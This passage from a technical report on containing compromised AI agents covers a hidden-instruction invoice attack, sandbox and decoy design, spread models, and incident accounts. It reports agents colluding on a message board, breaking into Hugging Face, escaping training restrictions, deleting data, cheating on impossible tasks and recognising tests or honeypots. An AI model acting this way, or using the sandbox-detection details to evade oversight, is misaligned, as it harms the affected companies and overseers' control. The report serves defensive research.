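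3. Keep Reader's credentials worthless outside the sandbox. The real services already reject its tokens, so the company only has to set up the imitation services to accept them. Replacing the tokens could create contradictions, because they may appear in Reader's notes or its model's input.
4. Connect each channel to a substitute. Reader gets a copy of the mailbox, a copy of the shared memory, and software that answers in place of Planner.
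5. Decide what may leave the sandbox, starting from nothing.
6. Record everything Reader receives, sends and attempts. Kreibich and colleagues recorded traffic both inside their farm and at its outer connection. With two such records, the company can check whether anything got out that the gateway failed to report.
7. Tell the real Planner, Payments, Records and any outside contacts to ignore anything that arrives in Reader's name. Give the replacement that processes the real invoices a different name.

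The company should finish all seven steps before it starts the copy. It should also keep the notice to the other agents out of the shared memory until it has made the copy that Reader will use, or Reader could read about its own quarantine.

Suppose the copy starts at 11.00. Reader finds another invoice from the same supplier, for £12,500, and asks Planner to pay it to the new account. The software standing in for Planner accepts the request, and at 11.06 the copied memory shows the invoice as paid, with a payment reference. Neither the real Planner nor the bank has received anything.

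Reader will now act as if the payment went through, and its next step may reveal something useful. If it emails the reference to an address in the hidden text, the company can search its other logs for that address. If Reader looks the payment up again at 11.20, the substitute has to return the same amount, account and reference. Whether it does depends on the kind of substitute.

### Four kinds of substitute

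The decoy tools that Rassul and Rashid use as alarms can return an error, because an agent's call is enough to trigger the alarm. A substitute in a sandbox has to keep answering as the real service would. The company could use recorded replies, a clone of the service, replies written by a language model, or the real service with write access disabled.

| Substitute | Realism | Cost | What could leak | Consistency over many turns |
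|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded replies | Exact for requests seen before, poor for new ones | Low | Any real data left in the recordings | Poor, because the replies don't reflect what the agent has done |
| Cloned service | High, because it runs the real software | A second system to set up and keep current | Any real data copied into the clone | High, because the software keeps track of changes |
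| Replies from a language model | Plausible for almost any request | A model call for each new reply | Little, if the model never sees real data | Poor, unless other software keeps a record of the facts |
| Real service, writing disabled | Highest when the agent only reads | Few new machines, but changes to a live system | All live data the agent can read, and real harm if the write block fails | Poor, because the agent's changes disappear |

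Recorded replies are most useful for repeating a test. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti, in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, point out that malware often depends on outside servers that the analyst doesn't control, so the same program can behave differently between runs. With recordings, every copy of Reader gets the same reply to the same request, but they contain no reply to a new request.

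A clone avoids the mistakes people make when they write an imitation from a service's specification. The imitation mail server in GQ followed the email standard so strictly that some spam programs, which deviated from it in small ways, never got as far as sending a message. The researchers noticed only because they saw many connections but hardly any spam. A clone of a real mail server would probably have tolerated more of these errors.

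Disabling writes on a real service may take less work than cloning it, but it exposes live data to a possibly compromised agent, and even reading can have side effects, such as marking an email as opened. The nearest tested design is the shadow honeypot, which shares live data and undoes any changes an attack makes. This works for single web requests, but Reader's tasks can span several requests. If it filed an account number and looked it up a minute later, the number would be missing because the change had been undone. A temporary layer could store Reader's changes and combine them with the live data, but the company would then have built much of a clone and the data would still be exposed.

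For Reader, the company would do best to clone the mailbox and the shared memory, since it already runs that software. It can use a language model to write Planner's messages, as long as every amount, account and reference in them comes from a small database.

### What may leave the sandbox

The safest rule is that nothing may leave, but Reader can't run at all without its model. Kreibich and colleagues faced the same problem with malware, much of which does nothing until it receives orders from a server on the internet. They began by blocking all outside contact and sending every connection to a sink server, which accepts anything and gives no meaningful reply. They then studied what the malware was trying to do, allowed only the traffic they understood and judged safe, and ran it again. GQ could treat a connection in six ways, each of which has a use for Reader:

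| Treatment | What happens to the connection | Possible use for Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | It reaches its destination unchanged | Requests to the model |
| Rate-limit | It gets through, but only at a limited rate | A cap on requests to the model |
| Drop | The gateway discards it | Attempts to reach unknown machines |
| Reflect | It goes to a sink server | Outgoing email |
| Redirect | It goes to a different destination | Reads and writes to the shared memory |
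| Rewrite | The containment server changes its content | New invoices, with real bank details replaced |

The gateway should make an exception for only one model from one provider. It should also turn off any tools that the provider runs on its own servers, such as web search, because those would act outside the sandbox. If the company can run the model on its own machines, it doesn't need the exception.

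Letting out even one harmless-looking message can cause trouble. In June 2009 Kreibich and colleagues were studying the Waledac family of spam-sending programs. The programs became inactive when the imitation mail server didn't answer as Google's would, so the researchers let through a single test message to Google. Google recognised the sender as malware and reported it to the services that list spammers, one of which then listed the farm's addresses. The researchers stopped allowing such messages. A single permitted email from Reader could reveal to the attacker that the company is watching, or leak data that nobody noticed in it.

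In 2008, common descriptions of the Storm network of infected machines held that some of them only relayed messages. Kreibich and colleagues redirected nearly all outgoing traffic from such machines anyway, and caught someone trying to use them to plant malicious code on websites. A rule based on what Reader was supposed to do could miss a new instruction in the same way.

A sandbox can also be more open than its operator thinks. In some tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner, they did have access, and they broke into real systems, which they treated as part of the exercise. The operator should therefore test the boundary from inside with a harmless program before starting the agent.

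A boundary that protects the operator may not protect outsiders. In its July 2026 tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used virtual machines to isolate the agents from its own infrastructure, but these did not protect outsiders because AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet.

### AgentTrap and AgentSnare

Most recent research on decoys for AI agents concerns attackers' agents. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) places a decoy beside a real weakness in a web application and leaves both open. Ordinary users have no reason to visit the decoy, but an agent searching for weaknesses tends to find it. A language model then writes replies based on the agent's earlier requests and the state of the real application. The replies become more promising the longer the agent persists, until the decoy prompts it for a secret key from the attacker's own machine.

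Eight attack agents, each running on two models, made three attempts per model under each condition, giving 48 attempts per condition. They exploited the real weakness in 46 attempts with no defence, 44 with a fixed decoy reply and 38 with AgentTrap. In nine of the AgentTrap attempts, the agent also handed over a key. Two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, handed over all nine keys and accounted for six of the eight fewer exploits with AgentTrap than with no defence. AgentTrap had little effect on the other six agents. Three agents running on Claude models recognised the request for a key as an attempt to steal it and refused.

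Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, tried to keep an agent inside a decoy for much longer. Their decoy is an imitation computer that grows as the agent explores it:

1. The web application advertises what looks like a maintenance login, and an agent that uses it enters the decoy.
2. When the agent asks for something that doesn't exist yet, such as a settings file, a small language model proposes its contents.
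3. Separate software checks the proposal. It has to suit the command, agree with everything the agent has already seen, and contain no real secrets.
4. If the proposal passes, the software adds it to a permanent record of facts about the decoy. Later requests for the same file use that record without calling the model.

The small model had learned from simulated attacks. For each request, a larger model wrote several possible replies, and the simulation estimated which would keep an attacker exploring the decoy. The small model then trained on 24,807 of the selected replies.

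Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested AgentSnare on 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from real software flaws. Each of four models attacked every application three times. In the table, an attack counts as successful if at least one of the three runs exploited the real application.

| Defence | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Claims of success based on decoy evidence | Successful attacks, out of 60 |
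|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 |
| 13 kinds of planted bait | – | – | 29 |
| Cowrie, a scripted imitation computer | 15.6% | 28.9% | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, with replies from a language model | 28.4% | 71.4% | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 89.5% | 0 |

The planted bait made no difference because the agents ignored it or dismissed it after a check or two. AgentSnare's record of facts seems to matter more than the quality of the writing. In a smaller test, another attacking model compromised 6 of the 15 applications when there was no defence, 4 when GPT-6 Luna wrote replies turn by turn, and 1 when GPT-6 Luna worked with the record. With the full system, which uses a much smaller trained model, it compromised none, although a difference of one application could easily be chance.

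AgentSnare is also fast and fairly cheap. The median delay was about 160 milliseconds per command, even with 32 attackers at once, and the model ran on a single graphics processor. Using a frontier model from a commercial provider would cost $0.72 to $3.61 for each attacker it kept busy.

The two systems' results are hard to compare. In the AgentTrap test, nearly every attack succeeded when there was no defense, so the agents may have found the real weakness before the decoy could distract them. The applications in the AgentSnare test were harder to attack, and the attackers had up to 200 tool calls during which they could be misled. Both systems also leave the real target open, so they work only while the agent prefers the decoy. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports that an agent ignored optional decoys and went to a genuine leak. Closing the leak and placing bait there stopped the theft, but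 closing it without bait worked equally well.

### Moving a confirmed attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that watches each visitor to a web application. Suspicious requests mark a visitor as a suspect. Contacting a decoy, using a fake credential or attacking a part of the application that the defenders expected to be weak confirms the visitor as an attacker. The router then sends all of that visitor's new requests to a clone with its own network, storage and fake secret. Two Claude agents plan the decoys in advance from the application's source code, which took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 per application.

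Roh and colleagues tested the system on 40 CVE-Bench applications and 20 new ones. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies used in real break-ins in 2026.

| Attacker and applications | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with redirection | Attack worked on the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not reported |
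| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new applications | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Only 31 of the 40 redirected ARTEX runs on CVE-Bench were valid, but none of the invalid runs that Roh and colleagues recorded compromised the real application either. The last column is the best evidence that redirection works as intended, because it shows that ARTEX often carried out a complete, working attack on the clone instead of the real application.

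The danger is that an attack can reach the real application before the switch. The router usually confirmed ARTEX within 5 or 6 requests and 20 to 27 seconds, but in 2 of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, requests carrying an attack got through first. In another run, ten requests already in progress when the router switched finished at the real application. None of these requests did any harm. For an agent like Payments, though, one such request could be a transfer, so the company should hold Reader's calls before it redirects anything.

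Roh and colleagues did not compare redirection with simply blocking the attacker at the same moment, so their results don't show that redirecting is safer. Their test for false alarms was also limited. An automated visitor that only followed links never triggered redirection in 117 runs, but real users also log in, search and upload files. A user mistakenly confirmed as an attacker would stay on the clone, because the router never moves anyone back.

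### When the suspect is the operator's own agent

No published experiment appears to have redirected an operator's own compromised agent to a decoy and measured the result. The closest evidence is research on attackers' agents, but the situation differs in several ways when the agent belongs to the operator.

In most respects, a company can redirect its own agent more easily than an outside attacker's. AgentSnare has to attract an agent that could go elsewhere, whereas Reader's harness can send every tool call to the gateway. Roh and colleagues say the most exposed assumption in their design is that the router can recognise a returning visitor, because it treats an attacker who changes identity as a new one. The company avoids this problem because it knows which process is Reader. It also controls what Reader sees, so it can give one copy of Reader the original invoice and another a clean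 version, then compare what they do.

The company can also read far more than a defender facing an outsider's agent, who sees only the requests that arrive. Reader's harness records its inputs, tool calls and often some of its model's reasoning. If a thief is using Reader's token from elsewhere, the company loses this advantage, but it may still be able to tell the thief's requests from Reader's. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that identified which of 15 models was behind an attack with about 90% accuracy. The decoys require the agent to name its model, and if it gives no valid name, software compares its writing with samples from known models. If the requests made with Reader's token came from a different model than Reader's, the company would have good reason to suspect a thief.

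The main disadvantage is that Reader may know the real environment. An outsider's agent has usually never seen the system it attacks, so an imitation only has to be plausible. Reader has months of notes about real suppliers, past invoices and the way Planner usually answers. Any substitute that doesn't match those notes could reveal the sandbox. Deleting the notes would remove the mismatch but would also change the agent the company wants to study.

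The sandbox may have to convince the attacker as well as Reader. Reader may believe that the payment arrived, but whoever sent the invoice is waiting for £48,000, can see that it didn't arrive, and may stop sending instructions. The company can therefore expect to learn more about the instructions Reader already holds than about the attacker's later plans.

### What behaviour in the sandbox can prove

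Some agents recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which the attack agent Rouxii correctly identified honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt included advice on how to spot them, and in 19% without it. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in the 80 runs with Roh and colleagues' defences active, while ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs.

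An agent can also recognize the deception only in part. In five of those ARTEX runs, the final report called one item a decoy but presented another planted secret as real. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested AgentSnare against Rouxii, the attacker spent about as much of its effort on the decoy as an unwarned attacker. But the share of its success claims that relied on decoy evidence fell from 96.5% to 77.6%.

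An agent that recognises the sandbox still can't leave it if the gateway works. Kreibich and colleagues make the same distinction for malware, where an imitation may fail to keep a program active but tight containment still prevents harm. The company does lose information, because an agent that knows it is in a sandbox may behave well only while it is there.

The agent may also notice the redirection without giving any sign of it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both how well models can distinguish a test from real use and how inclined they are to do so. An agent's reasoning doesn't always make clear whether it believes it is in a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent in AISI's July tests reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, yet seems to have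 concluded that the developers there were part of the test.

A compromised agent can also behave normally in the sandbox without recognising it. A backdoor may need a trigger that the sandbox doesn't contain, or an instruction may apply only at the end of the month. The company may stop watching too soon. Even among computer worms, which people expect to act fast, Kreibich and colleagues found several that took more than three minutes to spread to the next machine, and one that took over seven.

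An invented calculation shows how little a calm run proves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Reader is compromised. If it is, there is a 50% chance that it recognises the sandbox. A compromised Reader misbehaves in 80% of runs if it takes the sandbox for real and in 10% if it doesn't, so it misbehaves in 45% of runs overall. A healthy Reader does something that looks harmful in 2% of runs. After one calm run, the chance that Reader is compromised is

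0.5 × 0.55 / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 36%.

That is far above the 0.5% at which quarantine was worthwhile in the earlier example. If Reader misbehaves, the chance rises to about 96%.

Repeating the test helps less than it seems to, because copies of Reader that start from the same state in the same sandbox will probably all recognise the sandbox or all fail to. In that case, the chance of compromise after ten calm runs is still about 18%. If the company treated the ten runs as independent, it would put the chance at 0.3% and might conclude that Reader was safe.

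Harmful behaviour is stronger evidence of compromise, but not proof. *Optional Traps* describes a harmless AI client that took bait meant for attackers. An agent may also do things it would otherwise avoid if it thinks it is in an exercise, as Anthropic's models may have done when they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later replicated the behaviour from those incidents in simulated environments, but says it is hard to build tests that predict a model's real-world behaviour.

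For comparison, the company can run a healthy agent with the same model and job in the same sandbox. If that agent also sends strange emails, the sandbox or the model may be the cause. The original invoice is a better test than routine work because it contains the hidden instructions that Reader appears to have followed. If Reader files the false account number from that invoice again, but correctly handles a copy without the hidden instructions, the company has good evidence of how the attack began.

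## What an agent can do before quarantine takes effect

Reader filed the false account number at 9.15. The bank held the resulting transfer at 9.40, and the company traced the number back to Reader at 9.50. Suppose the company ordered a quarantine at once and had closed every channel by 9.52. The exposure window, which runs from an agent's first harmful action until quarantine is fully in force, was then 37 minutes. It has four parts:

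| Part | What has to happen | Time for Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person or a monitor notices the harm | 25 minutes |
| Decide | The operator works out which agent to stop and orders it | 10 minutes |
| Transmit | The order reaches every control that has to act | A few seconds |
| Enforce | Those controls close their channels | About 2 minutes |

Closing the channels in half the time would have shortened the window by only one minute. The company would gain much more from noticing the false entry sooner.

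### Harm from a single agent

If an agent takes *a* harmful actions per hour, each doing harm *h* on average, the expected harm over a window of *W* hours is

*H* = *a* × *h* × *W*.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives an idea of *a*. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up Hugging Face's daily counts to 17,613 actions over about four and a half days. That is about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds, across all the agents involved. At that rate, they would take one or two actions in 35 seconds, about 80 in half an hour and about 400 in two and a half hours.

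The average harm is less informative. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of the actions failed, so a small share of them did nearly all the damage.

For an agent like Payments, one action may do all the harm, and the company cares mainly about whether that action happens before quarantine. If harmful actions come at random times, the probability of at least one is

1 − *e*^(−*aW*).

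If a compromised Payments agent attempts one fraudulent transfer an hour on average, there is a 46% chance that it will send at least one in the 37 minutes before quarantine takes effect. Halving that time reduces the chance to 27%.

### When the compromise spreads

A compromise that passes from agent to agent makes delay much more expensive. Suppose each compromised agent compromises *β* others per second, as long as everyone it contacts is healthy. If *I* agents are compromised, the number grows at the rate

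d*I*/d*t* = *βI*, which gives *I*(*t*) = *I*₀*e*^(*βt*),

where *I*₀ is the number at the start. This is exponential growth, and the number doubles every ln 2 / *β* seconds.

It can't continue forever, because compromised agents increasingly contact others that are already compromised. In a system of *N* agents, only a share 1 − *I*/*N* of the contacts reach a healthy agent, so

d*I*/d*t* = *βI*(1 − *I*/*N*), which gives *I*(*t*) = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*I*₀ − 1)*e*^(−*βt*)).

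This is logistic growth. It looks exponential at first and levels off as the system runs out of healthy agents.

Suppose the number doubles every 20 seconds, starting from one agent. The table shows how many agents are compromised by the time the operator stops them all:

| Delay | Exponential growth | Logistic growth, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 1 minute | 8 | 7.5 |
| 2 minutes | 64 | 39 |
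| 4 minutes | 4,096 | 98 |

While healthy agents are plentiful, a 35-second delay therefore multiplies the number of compromised agents by about 3.4, and a two-minute delay multiplies it by 64. The total harm depends on the combined time the compromised agents have been active, which under exponential growth from one agent is (*e*^(*βW*) − 1)/*β* seconds. After two minutes, this would be about 30 minutes, compared with two minutes for an agent that infects no others.

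The 20-second doubling time is invented. The equations also assume that any agent can contact any other, that a newly compromised agent starts spreading the attack immediately, that nobody cleans any agents, and that a single order stops every agent at the end. The first assumption doesn't hold at the invoice company, where the agents work in a chain. The false number reached Planner at 9.25, Payments at 9.35 and Records at 9.45, so the number of affected agents rose by one every ten minutes until there were none left to affect.

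A shared component can spread a compromise faster than exponential spread between agents. If every agent loads the same poisoned update at the same time, they may all be compromised a moment later without exchanging any messages.

### What worms taught about reaction time

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), used the same equations to ask how fast defenders must react to a computer worm. They based their simulations on Code-Red v2, which infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. Each infected machine in the simulation tried 10 random internet addresses per second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 2³² possible addresses,

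*β* = 10 × 360,000 / 2³² ≈ 0.00084 per second.

An infected machine took about 20 minutes on average to infect another, and the number of infected machines initially doubled about every 14 minutes.

Moore and colleagues compared two ways to contain the worm:

- With *address blacklisting*, defenders identify each infected machine and everyone else ignores its traffic. They have to repeat this for every new infection.
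- With *content filtering*, defenders work out what the worm's data looks like and block anything that matches. One description stops every copy of the worm.

Their reaction time covers detection, notifying all participants, and activating the block. It includes no time for a human decision because they concluded that containment would have to be automatic.

In the worm study, a defence counted as completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. Even if every machine took part, blacklisting had to work within 20 minutes and content filtering within two hours. Against a worm ten times as fast, blacklisting had to work within 3 minutes to keep infections to 10%, and filtering within 18. Against a worm a hundred times as fast, filtering had to work within about 2 minutes.

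The 20-minute limit is the same as the average time an infected machine took to infect another. If defenders isolate each machine within *W* seconds of its infection, each infected machine infects about *βW* others. The outbreak dies out when *βW* is below 1, because each generation of infections is smaller than the last. If *βW* is above 1, the worm keeps spreading even though defenders eventually isolate every infected machine.

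The same rule applies to quarantining agents one by one. If compromises double every 20 seconds, each compromised agent takes about 29 seconds to compromise another, so the operator has to quarantine each one within 29 seconds. Control Room, OpenAI's stop system, can take up to 35 seconds to carry out an order. If every agent stayed active for that long, each would compromise about 1.2 others, and the number of compromised agents would still double about once a minute.

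Content filtering for agents would mean blocking the harmful text everywhere at once. Like taint tracing, this works better for an account number than for instructions that a model can reword. Moore and colleagues recognised the same weakness in filtering worms, which works no better than blacklisting if every infected machine sends a different version.

Moore and colleagues also tested incomplete coverage. With a two-hour reaction time, filtering at the customer networks in 75% of the internet's separately run networks left more than 25% of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers, which carry traffic between many other networks, kept the figure below 5%. But a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines even when the 100 largest providers filtered traffic. Those providers covered 99.7% of the paths between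 networks, and no reaction time was short enough to make up for the uncovered 0.3%.

Controls on agents are better placed where most traffic has to pass, such as a model gateway or a shared memory. Even a system that stops agents quickly may fail if a few of them can communicate outside it.

An operator should also plan for outbreaks that spread faster than average. After four hours without containment, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average and 80% at the 95th percentile. When the worm happened to find several victims early, it stayed ahead of its average spread.

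### How compromises spread between language-model agents

Researchers have shown that attacks can pass between language-model agents, but there is less evidence about how quickly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews experiments in which malicious text survived in stored data and spread through documents, configuration files and messages. It also covers a worm, driven by a language model, that planned its own break-ins and copied itself across different kinds of laboratory machines.

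The defence tests described earlier give some idea of the rate, but they measured time in rounds of messages, not seconds. In the tests of G-Safeguard, the share of agents giving wrong answers to commonsense questions rose from about 29% at the start to 46% after three rounds when there was no defence. If the logistic equation applied, the ratio of compromised to healthy agents would double in just under three rounds. Doubling would take about as long as in the 20-second example if each round lasted seven seconds, but nearly three minutes if each lasted a minute. This is a rough estimate, because some of the wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes.

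Whether a compromise keeps spreading can depend on how different kinds of agents interact. For example, suppose a system has reading agents and agents that can act on the outside world, and each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.5 others of its own kind and 0.6 of the other kind. Within either group alone, the attack would die out because each compromised agent would compromise fewer than one other. When the two groups interact, each compromised agent compromises 1.1 others on average, so the attack grows.

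Matsuoka works through a less symmetrical example with a combined factor of 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside channels and limiting what they can store reduces it to 0.381. After ten generations, a factor of 1.092 would make a generation about 2.4 times as large as the original, while a factor of 0.381 would shrink it to less than a ten-thousandth of the original size. The example shows why an operator should cut links between groups, but its numbers are illustrative and don't measure how much this would help in practice.

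Matsuoka is mainly concerned about a larger scenario, in which hidden instructions lie dormant in many agents until a trigger makes the agents destroy data together. Researchers have demonstrated the parts separately, but Matsuoka found no public case of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026. The instructions could arrive through a popular add-on, so watching for spread between agents might not reveal them.

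The best-measured real case is the message board that OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

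If "a few hours" means three, the number of participants initially doubled about every half hour. It then grew from 50 to 1,200 in about five days, doubling roughly once a day. Neither figure measures infection as the equations define it. OpenAI kept launching new agents, and many found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task. But the board clearly changed what agents could do. They divided up the work, shared stolen credentials and reached results they couldn't have reached alone.

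### The Hugging Face break-in

The same incident shows how much time an operator can lose between an alert and a stop. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence, in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages through a shared software repository, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. |
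| 5 July | After the repository failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brought a rebuilt repository online and resumed the evaluations. |
| 8 July | New agents reached the internet and built another message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. |
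| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders began stopping the evaluation runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in and blocked new runs of the evaluation. |

The first delay was mainly in deciding to cut the agents off, so a faster way of doing it would not have helped. On 27 June, responders already knew that agents were communicating through the repository and using it to reach other systems, but OpenAI did not cut them off for another eight days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

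The containment on 5 July removed the agents' access but not the reasons for their behaviour. The agents that built the second board ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed. The evaluation also still contained tasks that no model had ever solved, which made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI restarted the evaluations with much the same model and tasks, so it is not surprising that the agents looked for another way to communicate.

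In under 13 hours, the agents that attacked Hugging Face went from running code in one part of its production systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines. Dubach reports that Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. METR found that many agents' runs had ended on 12 July, but could not establish why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so its responders could not have ended it.

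On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the agents 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. They ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but six days after that attack ended, they regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

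The first attempts to stop the agents did not complete the quarantine. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, but it then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Strictly defined, the exposure window lasted until at least 29 July, though most of the danger had passed by then.

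OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would be a large improvement in detection, but earlier alerts will help only if OpenAI acts on them. On 27 June, responders investigated an alert and let the run continue.

### A stop that failed and a deletion that took seconds

In September, the delay was in enforcing the shutdown. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model got past the internet restrictions in its training environment. It reached an outside chatbot, according to NDTV. The run failed to stop automatically, and somebody had to shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

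OpenAI said the failed stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Because the stop failed, people questioned a decision that should have been settled. Control Room should shorten this kind of delay, but an operator should also check that each stop has worked. For example, if a job is still producing output a minute after the order, the system could alert someone with the authority to shut down the machines.

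An AI coding agent reportedly deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds. Even if a monitor had recognised the deletion immediately and sent a stop order, a system that can take 35 seconds to carry out the order could have been too late. When a single command can do this much damage, the operator has to control the command before it runs or keep backups that the agent cannot reach.

### How quickly automated responses work

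Software can respond much faster than OpenAI's staff did in July, but a language model still needs time to understand what has happened. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) builds incident response into an agent's own loop, using plain-language rules that each specify a tool, a condition to check for and a remedy. After using the tool, the agent checks whether the condition holds. If it does, the agent carries out the remedy, ends the task and writes another rule to block similar plans in future.

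Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent running GPT-5. The table gives average times in seconds:

| Agent | Checking for an incident | Containing and repairing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 6.9 | 10.5 | 17 |
| Moves objects in a simulated environment | 8.6 | 22.2 | 31 |
| Uses a web browser | 11.7 | 25.9 | 38 |

Writing the rule to prevent a repeat took another 36 to 94 seconds, but by then the agent had dealt with the immediate problem.

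The responses usually worked when a remedy existed. The agents that moved objects caused 143 incidents, and AIR detected all of them and repaired 134. For browser agents, it repaired 43 of 47 incidents. It raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, although the browser agents failed 27 of their 35 harmless tasks for other reasons. Checking made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

In 18 of the 25 categories of incident involving coding agents, the harm was irreversible, as when the agent deleted or posted sensitive files. AIR checks each action after it has happened, so even an instant check would have been too late to prevent that harm. In those categories, AIR could only help prevent future incidents.

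AIR is also a poor fit for a compromised agent because it relies on the suspected agent to check itself. An agent following an attacker's instructions might report that nothing is wrong, or use the remedy as an excuse to delete evidence. The test agents had risky tasks but no reason to resist the response. A company could have a separate model do the checking with the same kinds of rules, though the times might be different.

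*Agentic RDZ* (Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues, 2026) concerns a system that lets people run wireless experiments while protecting existing users of nearby frequencies. In ten trials, the researchers changed an experiment's settings until it interfered with a simulated satellite receiver. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 then had to find the cause and choose a remedy. The test combined this slow response with a fast one that needs no language model.

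The agents took a median of 73.74 seconds to detect the problem, decide what to do, make the change and verify the result. They switched off only the part of the signal causing the interference, which preserved 76% of the experiment's capacity. The usual response would have been to shut down the whole experiment.

The system also has a "reflex", a simple program that compares interference with a fixed limit every 100 milliseconds. If interference exceeds the limit, the reflex applies a remedy that the operator prepared before the experiment. The decision takes 0.14 milliseconds, and the design allows 200 milliseconds for sensing and acting together. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a measured time for the complete response, so the agents' 73.74 seconds should be compared with the design target of 0.2 seconds. At the invented 20-second doubling time, a compromise would grow about thirteenfold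 before the agents finished and by less than 1% before the reflex did, if it met that target.

The invoice company could use both approaches. A simple rule could hold any transfer to an account that isn't on the company's approved list, and an investigating agent could then spend a minute or more tracing the account number. The agent's delay matters much less once the transfer is on hold.

Restricting what the investigating agent can order makes it safer to use, but doesn't make it dependable. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested agents that investigate an attack and submit a structured report. Ordinary software then checks the report's format and allows only actions that the operator listed in advance. In 18 simulated attacks, the agents produced a valid order to block the attacker 13 times, and each contained the attack. The software rejected four reports because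 they were missing information or had the wrong format, and in the remaining trial the agent decided not to act.

Rejecting a report protects the network from a badly formed order but leaves the attacker active. The operator therefore needs a safe default for when the agent doesn't produce a usable answer, such as holding the suspect's outgoing actions until a person can review them.

### Taking the decision out of the window

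An operator can remove most of the decision time by agreeing in advance which alerts will stop an agent. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. After the July incident, it also told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An agent could therefore remain active for about an hour after the first flag even if staff meet both limits, and the 35 seconds for Control Room would add about 1%.

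The new rule is still a major change from 27 June, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if on-call staff don't respond.

The pause can also come before the review. OpenAI describes a monitor for long tasks that can pause a session and then ask the user to examine it. The agent does nothing while the user decides, so even an hour's delay doesn't lengthen the exposure window.

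### Holding irreversible actions

A company can also delay the harm so that quarantine has time to catch up. Suppose it holds every irreversible action for a time *D* before carrying it out, and quarantine cancels anything still on hold. Only actions that the agent requested in the first *W* − *D* of the window can then do harm, so the expected harm becomes

*H* = *a* × *h* × (*W* − *D*), or zero if *D* is at least *W*.

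With Reader's 37-minute window, a 30-minute hold on transfers would leave seven minutes of exposure, and a one-hour hold would leave none. A supplier used to waiting weeks for payment is unlikely to notice an extra hour. The company could hold only transfers to new accounts, so that established suppliers see no change.

Such a hold protects the company only if the company can cancel the action in time, as in Airlock's timing rule, and the agent cannot release its own actions. The bank would still have sent the noon transfer if nobody had cancelled the booking.

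Deletions are good candidates for a delay. The storage system can hide a file or database from the agent immediately but keep the data for a few days. The deletion appears to have succeeded, so an uncompromised agent can keep working, and the operator can restore the data if the deletion was a mistake. A nine-second deletion would then be an inconvenience rather than a permanent loss, provided the agent's credentials do not also allow it to erase the retained copy.

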